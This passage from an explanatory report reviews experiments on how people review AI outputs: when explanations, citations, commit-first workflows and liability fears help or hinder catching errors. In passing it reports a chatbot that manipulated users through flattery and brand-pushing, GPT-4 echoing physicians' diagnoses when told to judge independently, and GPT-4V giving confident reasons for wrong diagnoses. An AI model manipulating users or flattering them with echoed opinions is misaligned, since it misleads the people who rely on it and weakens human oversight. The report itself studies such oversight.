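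People who thought about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered "what if" questions missed the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. A question about assumptions directs attention to what might be wrong with the plan, while a "what if" question can lead the reviewer to imagine a different plan. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

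The paper's statistics make this result less certain. In a model that adjusts for the task and participants' traits, the assumptions questions are associated with less accurate reviews than no questions. The same model shows more accurate reviews for drafts with errors, although the raw figures show less accurate reviews for those drafts. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in the model, but until someone settles this, the experiment is weak support for either kind of question.

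In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand. People without protection followed its steering 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% when a second AI system displayed a warning next to the manipulative messages. People who also had to write a reply to the warning did not do detectably better than people without protection. The researchers suggest that writing took attention away from the chatbot's message, though they did not measure attention. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

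The warning showed people which messages to distrust, while the writing task added work but no information. The exam guidelines added a requirement that proctors could meet only by finding something in the video. Requiring extra work seems most likely to help when that work is itself a check of the output.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some designers ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. A radiologist who has already written "suspicious" must change her mind to accept an AI's "normal", not just fail to object. If she rejects the AI's answer, she has a record of what she saw before the AI could influence her. That record may matter in court, since AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) reports that whether a radiologist reads images once or twice with AI can affect how jurors assign responsibility.

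*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice took no longer, but were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, which helps only when the answer is right.

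A larger trial with physicians produced a different pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. One group could consult a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then gave their answers to the AI, read its analysis and decided whether to change anything. The AI also produced a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

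| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Cases in which the AI listed all of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, so both ways of working with the AI did better than ordinary resources alone. The three-point difference between the two ways could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference.

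This is weak evidence against judging first, because the trial included no planted errors. The AI working alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it, so anything that led physicians to follow it sooner, even without reading its answers, was likely to raise their scores. The trial therefore gives some idea of what physicians lose by judging first when the AI is good, but not how many missed errors judging first prevents when the AI is wrong.

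Physicians can also abandon a better answer that they have already written down. Among those who answered before reading the AI's analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they read it, but fell in 8%.

As the last row of the table shows, the AI often repeated the physician's diagnoses when it could see her answer, even though the designers had told it to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of her diagnoses nearly half the time, compared with 3% when it answered without seeing them. A physician may then mistake a repetition of her own opinion for an independent second opinion. Software can prevent this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and by showing her the result only after she has committed to her own.

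### What the time buys

In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six physicians in that group had not followed the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised the difference to 92 seconds and made it significant. That is about 15% more time on a case that takes ten and a half minutes, which seems reasonable for an independent opinion on a difficult diagnosis.

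The extra time is much harder to justify for routine work. A physician with 40 draft messages a day would spend 20 minutes waiting if each draft appeared after a 30-second delay. If she had to work out each reply before seeing the draft, she would lose most of the time the drafts were supposed to save. A lighter version might ask her to note only the most dangerous condition the message could describe. A physician who had typed "ketoacidosis" would be unlikely to accept a reply about a stomach bug, but none of these experiments tested such a prompt.

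Ortmann Lee recommends matching friction to the stakes, so that a decision about someone's exam result is deliberately slow and a casual conversation with a chatbot is not. The right amount of friction also depends on the error rate. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, System B labeled 50 as doubtful, 19 of which were wrong, and 50 as confident, one of which was wrong. If the results of the meal experiment carried over, making the physician think first would prevent three or four mistakes among the doubtful drafts and cause one or two. Among the confident drafts, it would cause two or three mistakes and probably prevent none.

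## Whether reasons and sources expose errors or hide them

If extra work helps only when it is itself a check, its value depends on what the output gives the reviewer to check. Most language models add a paragraph of reasons to an answer, and many add links to sources. Researchers disagree about how these additions affect reviewers when the answer is wrong.

One side holds that a reason gives the reviewer something to refute. Suppose the reply about a stomach bug had added that the child showed no sign of diabetes, such as unusual thirst. If the parent's message mentioned thirst, a physician could reject the reply and quote that line.

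The other side holds that reasons persuade people whether or not they are true. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations and found some compelling even when they had little content. Developers often train models on people's ratings, which rewards such explanations. If a model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, a reader who judges answers by fluency will accept more of both.

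### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in two large experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training studied a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous cancer, then decided whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model gave each person ten right answers and two wrong ones.

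One group saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
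|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Written reasons came out best on average only because the AI was right five times in six. Compared with a bare answer, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, written reasons therefore raise accuracy only while

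4.8 × (1 − *p*) > 6.5 × *p*

which is true when *p* is below about 42%. A company that compared these formats by average accuracy would choose the one that led to the most missed errors.

To produce the written reasons, the researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph with the other model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain that diagnosis and say nothing else, so it had no opportunity to disagree. When the other model called one harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match.

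GPT-4V rarely invented such signs, but it often cited ones that were faint or ambiguous. A lay person who checked the photograph could see some asymmetry and take it as confirmation of the diagnosis. To reject the diagnosis, she would have to know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the reasons sound more confident, so a system that could also raise objections might mislead people less.

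### Did physicians catch the errors?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, its advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about two percentage points at most, whatever explanation came with it.

Accounts differ on how written reasons affected the physicians. Zewe writes in the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between predictions with and without written reasons.

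The share of cases in which the physician's first diagnosis was right rose by 25.8 percentage points with a bare prediction and 17.7 points with written reasons, according to both the preprint and DHInsights' account of the published article. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with reasons to 4.4 points better. The bare prediction did best in this sample, but because that interval includes zero, the experiment does not establish that written reasons help physicians less.

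The claim that physicians resisted the AI's errors also needs care. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice. But without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy could drop by at most 11 or 12 points, whereas the lay people started at about 70% and had much further to fall.

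Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the harm. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score does not change. A better measure would be how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives some support to the idea that experience helps. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After statistical adjustment, the deferential share was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

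The researchers also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. They report in the abstract that seeing it first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong, but the detailed results are weaker. Final accuracy did not differ significantly by order in either group. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average when they saw the AI's answer first, but this difference could be due to chance.

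Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those who saw written reasons. With 153 physicians divided between eight groups, that is about four people. The result is consistent with the veterinary X-ray experiment, in which radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, but it adds little evidence.

### When a reason can expose an error

In Zewe's article, Xu attributes the difference between clinicians and lay people to what they already know. A clinician has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against her training, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

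Suppose a model gives convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A reader who finds a reason convincing then learns nothing about whether the answer is right. She needs a test that wrong answers fail more often than right ones. The test has to use knowledge or records that don't come from the AI, because a model that has made a mistake can easily write several statements that agree with the mistake.

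She also has to carry out the test. Let *m* be the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept when they see no reasons. Once the system adds reasons, a share *t* of reviewers test them and accept a share *g* of the wrong outputs. The rest only read the reasons and accept a share *u*. The share of missed errors is then

*t* × *g* + (1 − *t*) × *u*

If reasons persuade those who only read them, *u* is higher than *m*. As long as *g* is lower than *m*, reasons then reduce missed errors only if

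*t* > (*u* − *m*)/(*u* − *g*)

Suppose reviewers accept 60% of wrong outputs when given no reasons, 70% when they only read the reasons and 20% when they test them. Giving reasons then reduces missed errors only if more than one in five reviewers test them. If reviewers have nothing independent to test the reasons against, those who try will accept at least as many wrong outputs as those who only read, and reasons can only add to missed errors. Even with good records, few reviewers will test the reasons if checking takes too long, as Lijo's cost model predicts.

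### Fact-checking with and without the evidence

An older experiment with a much weaker model shows how much the evidence matters. Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to make them as misleading as possible. A search program found ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-3.5 used them to explain why the claim was true or false. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly.

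| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

People with the AI's explanation were about as accurate overall as people with the passages (74% against 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the AI was wrong, they were less accurate than people with no help. Many participants wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the AI.

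Those who caught an error using only the explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, but then explained that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx.

Showing people arguments for both sides made them miss fewer errors but also reject more correct verdicts. For a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, one argument put him third and the other fifth. Readers could tell that one was wrong but had to look it up to know which. People most often decided by picking the side that seemed more convincing.

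The last row of the table fits the condition less well. People who had both the passages and the explanation could test the AI's reasons, and they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. They still did worse on the AI's errors than people who saw only the passages, although with 16 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

Gaps in the evidence explain some of these mistakes. By the researchers' figures, the passages lacked some necessary evidence for about 12 of the 44 claims that the AI got wrong. For the other 32, the passages contained all the evidence a reader needed. The AI's verdict may have influenced how people read them.

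### Reasons that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues also found that contradictions in explanations help expose errors. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, with answers from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half.

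People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The AI supplied both population figures, so readers could find the mistake with arithmetic and logic alone. Independent knowledge, as the condition uses the term, must therefore include a reader's own reasoning.

A contradiction is also good grounds for rejection, since anyone can repeat the calculation. But it doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because the mistake may be in the explanation. Many readers also missed or ignored these contradictions. If newer models contradict themselves less often, checking for contradictions will become a less useful way to find the errors that remain.

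### Easy decisions and hard ones

If readers need knowledge to test a reason, explanations should help most when people already have a good idea of the answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues tested this in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024). They had 200 people read short biographies and choose the subject's profession from five options. An AI system suggested an answer and was right 74% of the time. For half of the participants, it also highlighted the words that had most influenced its suggestion.

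The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most common answer, the difficulty score is

1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography counted as easy if more than 80% agreed on an answer, and as hard if fewer than 60% did.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlighting accepted slightly more wrong suggestions. Suppose the AI mistakes a psychologist for a physician and highlights the word "patients". A reader who is sure the person is a psychologist can see where the AI went wrong, but the highlight gives an undecided reader a reason to choose physician.

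The evidence for this pattern is modest and rests on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Harder biographies clearly led people to accept more wrong suggestions and to choose the right profession less often. The effect of highlighting also changed as biographies got harder, but that change was statistically significant only for how often people accepted wrong suggestions, not for how often they chose the right profession.

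The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues seem to contradict it, because a drawn path helped on hard mazes and not on easy ones. But a hard maze only takes longer to solve, and people can still check the path against its walls. A biography that could describe either of two professions may contain nothing that shows which one is right. The title of Zhang's paper goes too far, because people in the maze experiments could check the path without knowing the right exit.

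The condition also implies that explanations should help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. These figures give equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on other cases. Twenty did worse with explanations, and the average doesn't show whether the improvement came from catching the AI's errors.

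The radiologists in Spitzer's study followed wrong answers about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer. This result is less favourable to the condition, which implies that they should have missed fewer errors when given the reasoning, because they had the training to test it. However, the comparison rests on only four or five wrong answers in each group.

### Sources that few people open

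A link to a source should meet the condition better than a written reason, because it can lead to a record that the AI did not write. But few people follow these links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analyzed a month of browsing by 900 Americans, found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to Google's AI summaries. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) included a user study of several chatbots, in which ChatGPT's users checked references most often but clicked on only about 12% of them. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

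Professional reviewers might open more links than people looking something up for themselves, who often have little reason to check. But a reviewer who doesn't open the links may still trust the answer more because it includes them.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust. In the study, 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions.

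Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than real ones. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, and checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. When people had checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations, so seeing the address was apparently enough to remove the effect.

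This is good evidence that unopened citations can make an answer seem more trustworthy. But the researchers did not measure whether the answers were right or whether people acted on them, and Kim's experiment suggests that trust and acceptance can move in opposite directions.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
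| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to accept more of both right and wrong answers, as in the dermatology experiment. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet when the AI was wrong, people who saw only sources were more confident in their final answers than people who saw none (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). A designer who measured only confidence would have concluded that sources increased overreliance.

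Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. The AI's explanation seemed to make the Wikipedia passages less effective in Si's experiment too. Readers may feel less need for the evidence once they have a fluent summary. People also opened sources slightly less often when an explanation was included, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Opening a source is not enough

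Of Kim's 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened at least one source and 24.2% if they had opened none. On questions without sources, they answered correctly 19.5% of the time. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

Even so, people who opened a source gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the condition is not sufficient. The linked page also has to contain the fact that answers the question, and the reader has to find it and recognise what it means. People spent about two minutes on questions where they opened a source and one minute where they didn't. A single quoted line would take much less time to check than three whole web pages.

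People who opened none of the sources still did slightly better than people without sources, though the difference is small enough to be chance. By the figures above, they account for a little under half of the total improvement. If unopened sources only made wrong answers more persuasive, these people should have done worse. Kim and colleagues also suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking, which could help even a reader who doesn't click.

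Reviewers can't always count on sources as good as those in the experiment. Warren and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes misrepresent their sources or cite ones that don't exist. Software can catch some of these errors before a person sees the output, by checking that the source exists and contains the quoted line. The reviewer still has to judge whether that line supports the claim and whether the AI has left out another line that contradicts it.

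## Whether a rejection will stand against the AI's authority

A reviewer who finds a line in a source that contradicts the AI may still hesitate to reject its output if she expects colleagues, patients or a court to blame her for overruling it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one physician asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Other physicians worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI recommendation.

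*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this worry as a personal penalty, added to the ordinary consequences of a mistake, for someone who departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice has more to fear from a new crime than a judge whose decision matched the advice.

A simple version shows how this changes a review. Let *s* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the output is wrong. Accepting a wrong output costs her *L*, refusing a right one costs her *W*, and *B* is the extra blame for having refused it against the AI's advice. Leaving aside the work of rejecting, she should reject only if

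*s* × *L* > (1 − *s*) × (*W* + *B*)

If *L* and *W* are equal and there is no extra blame, she rejects any output that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If *B* is as large as *L*, she has to be 67% sure that the output is wrong before she rejects it, and if *B* is three times as large, 80% sure. When she is more than 50% sure but below that threshold, she accepts the output even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

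Reducing the blame, like reducing the work of rejecting, would make the reviewer reject more outputs of every kind. But a failed check gives her evidence of an error, and it also gives other people a reason not to blame her. If it makes her 95% sure of an error, she will reject the output even when *B* is 15 times *L*.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

To test whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine, researchers have to keep the error the same and change only its apparent source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI grader had.

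For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. Each teacher then entered a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
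|---|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh** | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| **Too lenient** | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and background, and 14% larger without the adjustment. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

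The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these subgroup differences are uncertain, but they don't suggest that people who know technology well will review it more strictly.

Why teachers deferred is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to the AI's higher perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility (the shares overlap). But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. If so, greater respect for its ability can't be the reason. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. It may also be that raising a pupil's mark above an impartial machine's looks like favouritism, while lowering it does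 not, but the experiment did not test this.

### Is the source to blame, or the error?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue in *NEJM AI* that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, physicians do not defer especially to machines, and one who reaches a wrong diagnosis by following a chatbot might have made the same error by following a colleague or a textbook. Qazi's trial cannot settle whether this is right, because no group received the same planted errors from a human.

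The teachers' experiment partly shows how much the AI label itself matters. For harsh marks, the adjusted figures suggest that about 82% of the gap remaining under the AI label would also have remained under the colleague label. Teachers left roughly half of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. For lenient marks, the researchers detected no additional effect from the AI label. Lu, Wang and Yin likewise found that it made no difference whether they presented a second opinion as a person's or an AI's. Most of the problem would therefore remain even if reviewers treated AI outputs as they treat a colleague's work.

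However, the harsh marks are a counterexample to the claim that the source never matters. They also involve a different kind of failure from the one Zwaan and colleagues describe. The teachers had a list of which answers were correct, so the suggested mark did not misinform them about the pupil's work, yet they still adjusted the AI's mark less than a colleague's. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis usually has no such list. It is still unclear whether the label matters when the reviewer is unsure of the facts, and Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could push the effect either way.

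The comparison also lacks a group that marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the distance from the fair mark may reflect the teachers' own ideas about marking. The stakes were low too, because the survey took about seven minutes and no real pupil received the mark.

### How mock jurors judge an override

Legal scholars once expected the law to discourage physicians from following an AI's unusual advice, because courts favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks.

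Participants read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

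| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| **Standard** | Overruled | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| **Nonstandard** | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| **Nonstandard** | Overruled | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, physicians who overruled the AI scored 1.22 points lower than physicians who gave the same dose on its advice, whichever dose it was. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered the score by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had advised it. So Americans cared about standard care, as the scholars expected, but they cared more about whether the physician had followed the AI's advice.

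In the 2023 American sample, the penalty for overruling the AI was only 0.42 points. German physicians showed a clear penalty only for a colleague who overruled the AI to give the nonstandard dose. German adults penalised a physician only slightly for overruling it to give the standard dose. The penalty seems to be real in the United States, but its size is uncertain, and the wording of the question changed between the two studies.

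The physicians in these stories did harm either by following bad AI advice or by rejecting good AI advice. In the American ratings, people judged them more leniently for following bad advice, even though the harm was equal. This difference is the extra blame *B* in the formula above.

In a study led by Bernstein, also in *NEJM AI*, participants gave a verdict instead of a rating. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports that more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Almost 75% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

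*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment with the same brain case that varied when the radiologist read the scan. When she read it only once, after seeing the AI's warning, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient. When she read it both before and after the warning, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. This is close to the 56% for a radiologist who never used AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty, though the two figures come from different samples.

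The radiologist was wrong both times, so people were crediting her for how she reached her decision. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of an independent first opinion from the benefit of looking twice.

Participants in the mock trials heard no competing experts, and Tobia and colleagues note that most real malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, although the likely verdict influences the settlement. A bigger limitation is that the physician's decision always ended in harm, whereas correctly rejecting bad advice usually prevents the injury that would have led to a lawsuit. None of these experiments asked people to judge a correct rejection, so they measure what a reviewer risks by rejecting advice but don't test whether a justified rejection would stand.

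### Do reviewers give way because of the record?

Grayson Baird, who worked on the study of double reading, believes the risk changes what radiologists do. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The patient may then have follow-up tests that the radiologist did not think necessary.

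A small experiment tested part of this. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from real AI systems, and these results were wrong for 12 patients. In one of these sessions, the radiologists heard that the hospital would delete the AI's results, and in the other two, that it would keep them on file. In the last session, they also saw a box around any area that the AI marked as suspicious.

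| On patients the AI got wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | Kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded follow-up scans | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Missed cancers | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

Radiologists made more mistakes when they expected the AI's result to be kept on file than when they expected it to be deleted. The difference was statistically significant for unneeded scans but not for missed cancers. Most of the harm occurred even when they expected the result to be deleted. Unneeded scans rose 35 points between the first session and the session with kept results, and keeping the record accounts for about five of those points.

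That is a minor share, as it was for the AI label on harsh marks. But the analysis included only five radiologists, and nobody could sue them over these X-rays. A real record might matter much more. Deleting the AI's results would be a poor remedy in any case, because a hospital needs them to find out how often the AI is wrong.

### Call workers who overruled risk scores

Field evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval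 to close it.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong inputs into the tool, so some families had received the wrong score. The researchers could therefore test whether reviewers caught errors in cases with real consequences, without planting the errors themselves. They examined 11,802 reports, including some from before the county began using the tool.

Workers had to persuade a supervisor each time they overruled the tool and left a case with the mandatory label uninvestigated. They still did so in 34% of all such cases, and in 43% of those that had the label only because of the fault.

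The call workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those with a higher true score and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had recognised real risk.

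These workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the score. They could see the county's records, which often contained the correct history even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both facts helped, but they cannot tell from their data how much. A "wrong" score means one that differed from the score the tool should have shown, and many of the differences were small. A family wrongly labelled mandatory could still have needed an investigation.

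Asking a supervisor for approval takes effort, which should discourage workers from overriding the AI. But approval also protects the worker, because the supervisor has accepted the grounds for the override and shares responsibility for it. Nobody has tested how these two effects balance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that helps explain why the grounds for an override matter. In Kentucky, judges overruled bail recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, which widened the racial gap in detention. An organisation that protected every override from criticism would protect those too. In Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount the ones that were too high. The Greek teachers did the opposite with harsh AI marks, so reviewers do not always defer to severe recommendations.

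De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias. The effect presumably holds only if people have to answer for what they accept as well as what they overrule.

### What makes a rejection defensible

An AI output can give a reviewer better grounds for rejecting it by making a claim specific enough to refute. If the AI marks a brain scan "abnormal", a radiologist who disagrees has to assert that the whole scan is normal. If the AI reports a possible bleed at a marked point, she can look there and find, for example, a calcium deposit that was already visible on last year's scan. Her disagreement is then about one spot, which another radiologist can check.

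The boxes on the chest X-rays are the closest test of this idea, and the result is inconclusive. With a box, unneeded scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, a difference of about two of the 40 readings, which could easily be chance. Missed cancers fell significantly, but the AI had called those X-rays normal, so they had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays left radiologists with more attention for the ones without. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times.

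Goulas and colleagues have registered a further experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether contextual and explanatory cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

A specific claim also lets the reviewer document a failed check by recording the claim, the evidence she compared it with, and what she found. In an interview with AJMC, Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard recommend careful documentation, but no experiment here tested whether such a record protects a reviewer or makes her readier to reject. The double reading comes closest because it gave jurors evidence of a careful process. Duolingo's rule that proctors should drop an alert when they see nothing suspicious also gave them grounds for rejecting it, though nobody challenged their decisions afterwards.

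Software could spare the reviewer extra work by saving the claim and the relevant image or line of text when she clicks "does not match".

Publishing the AI's error rates has the best evidence for helping a rejection stand. In the brain case where the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, the share of people who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. Bernstein says that people who know the AI is imperfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

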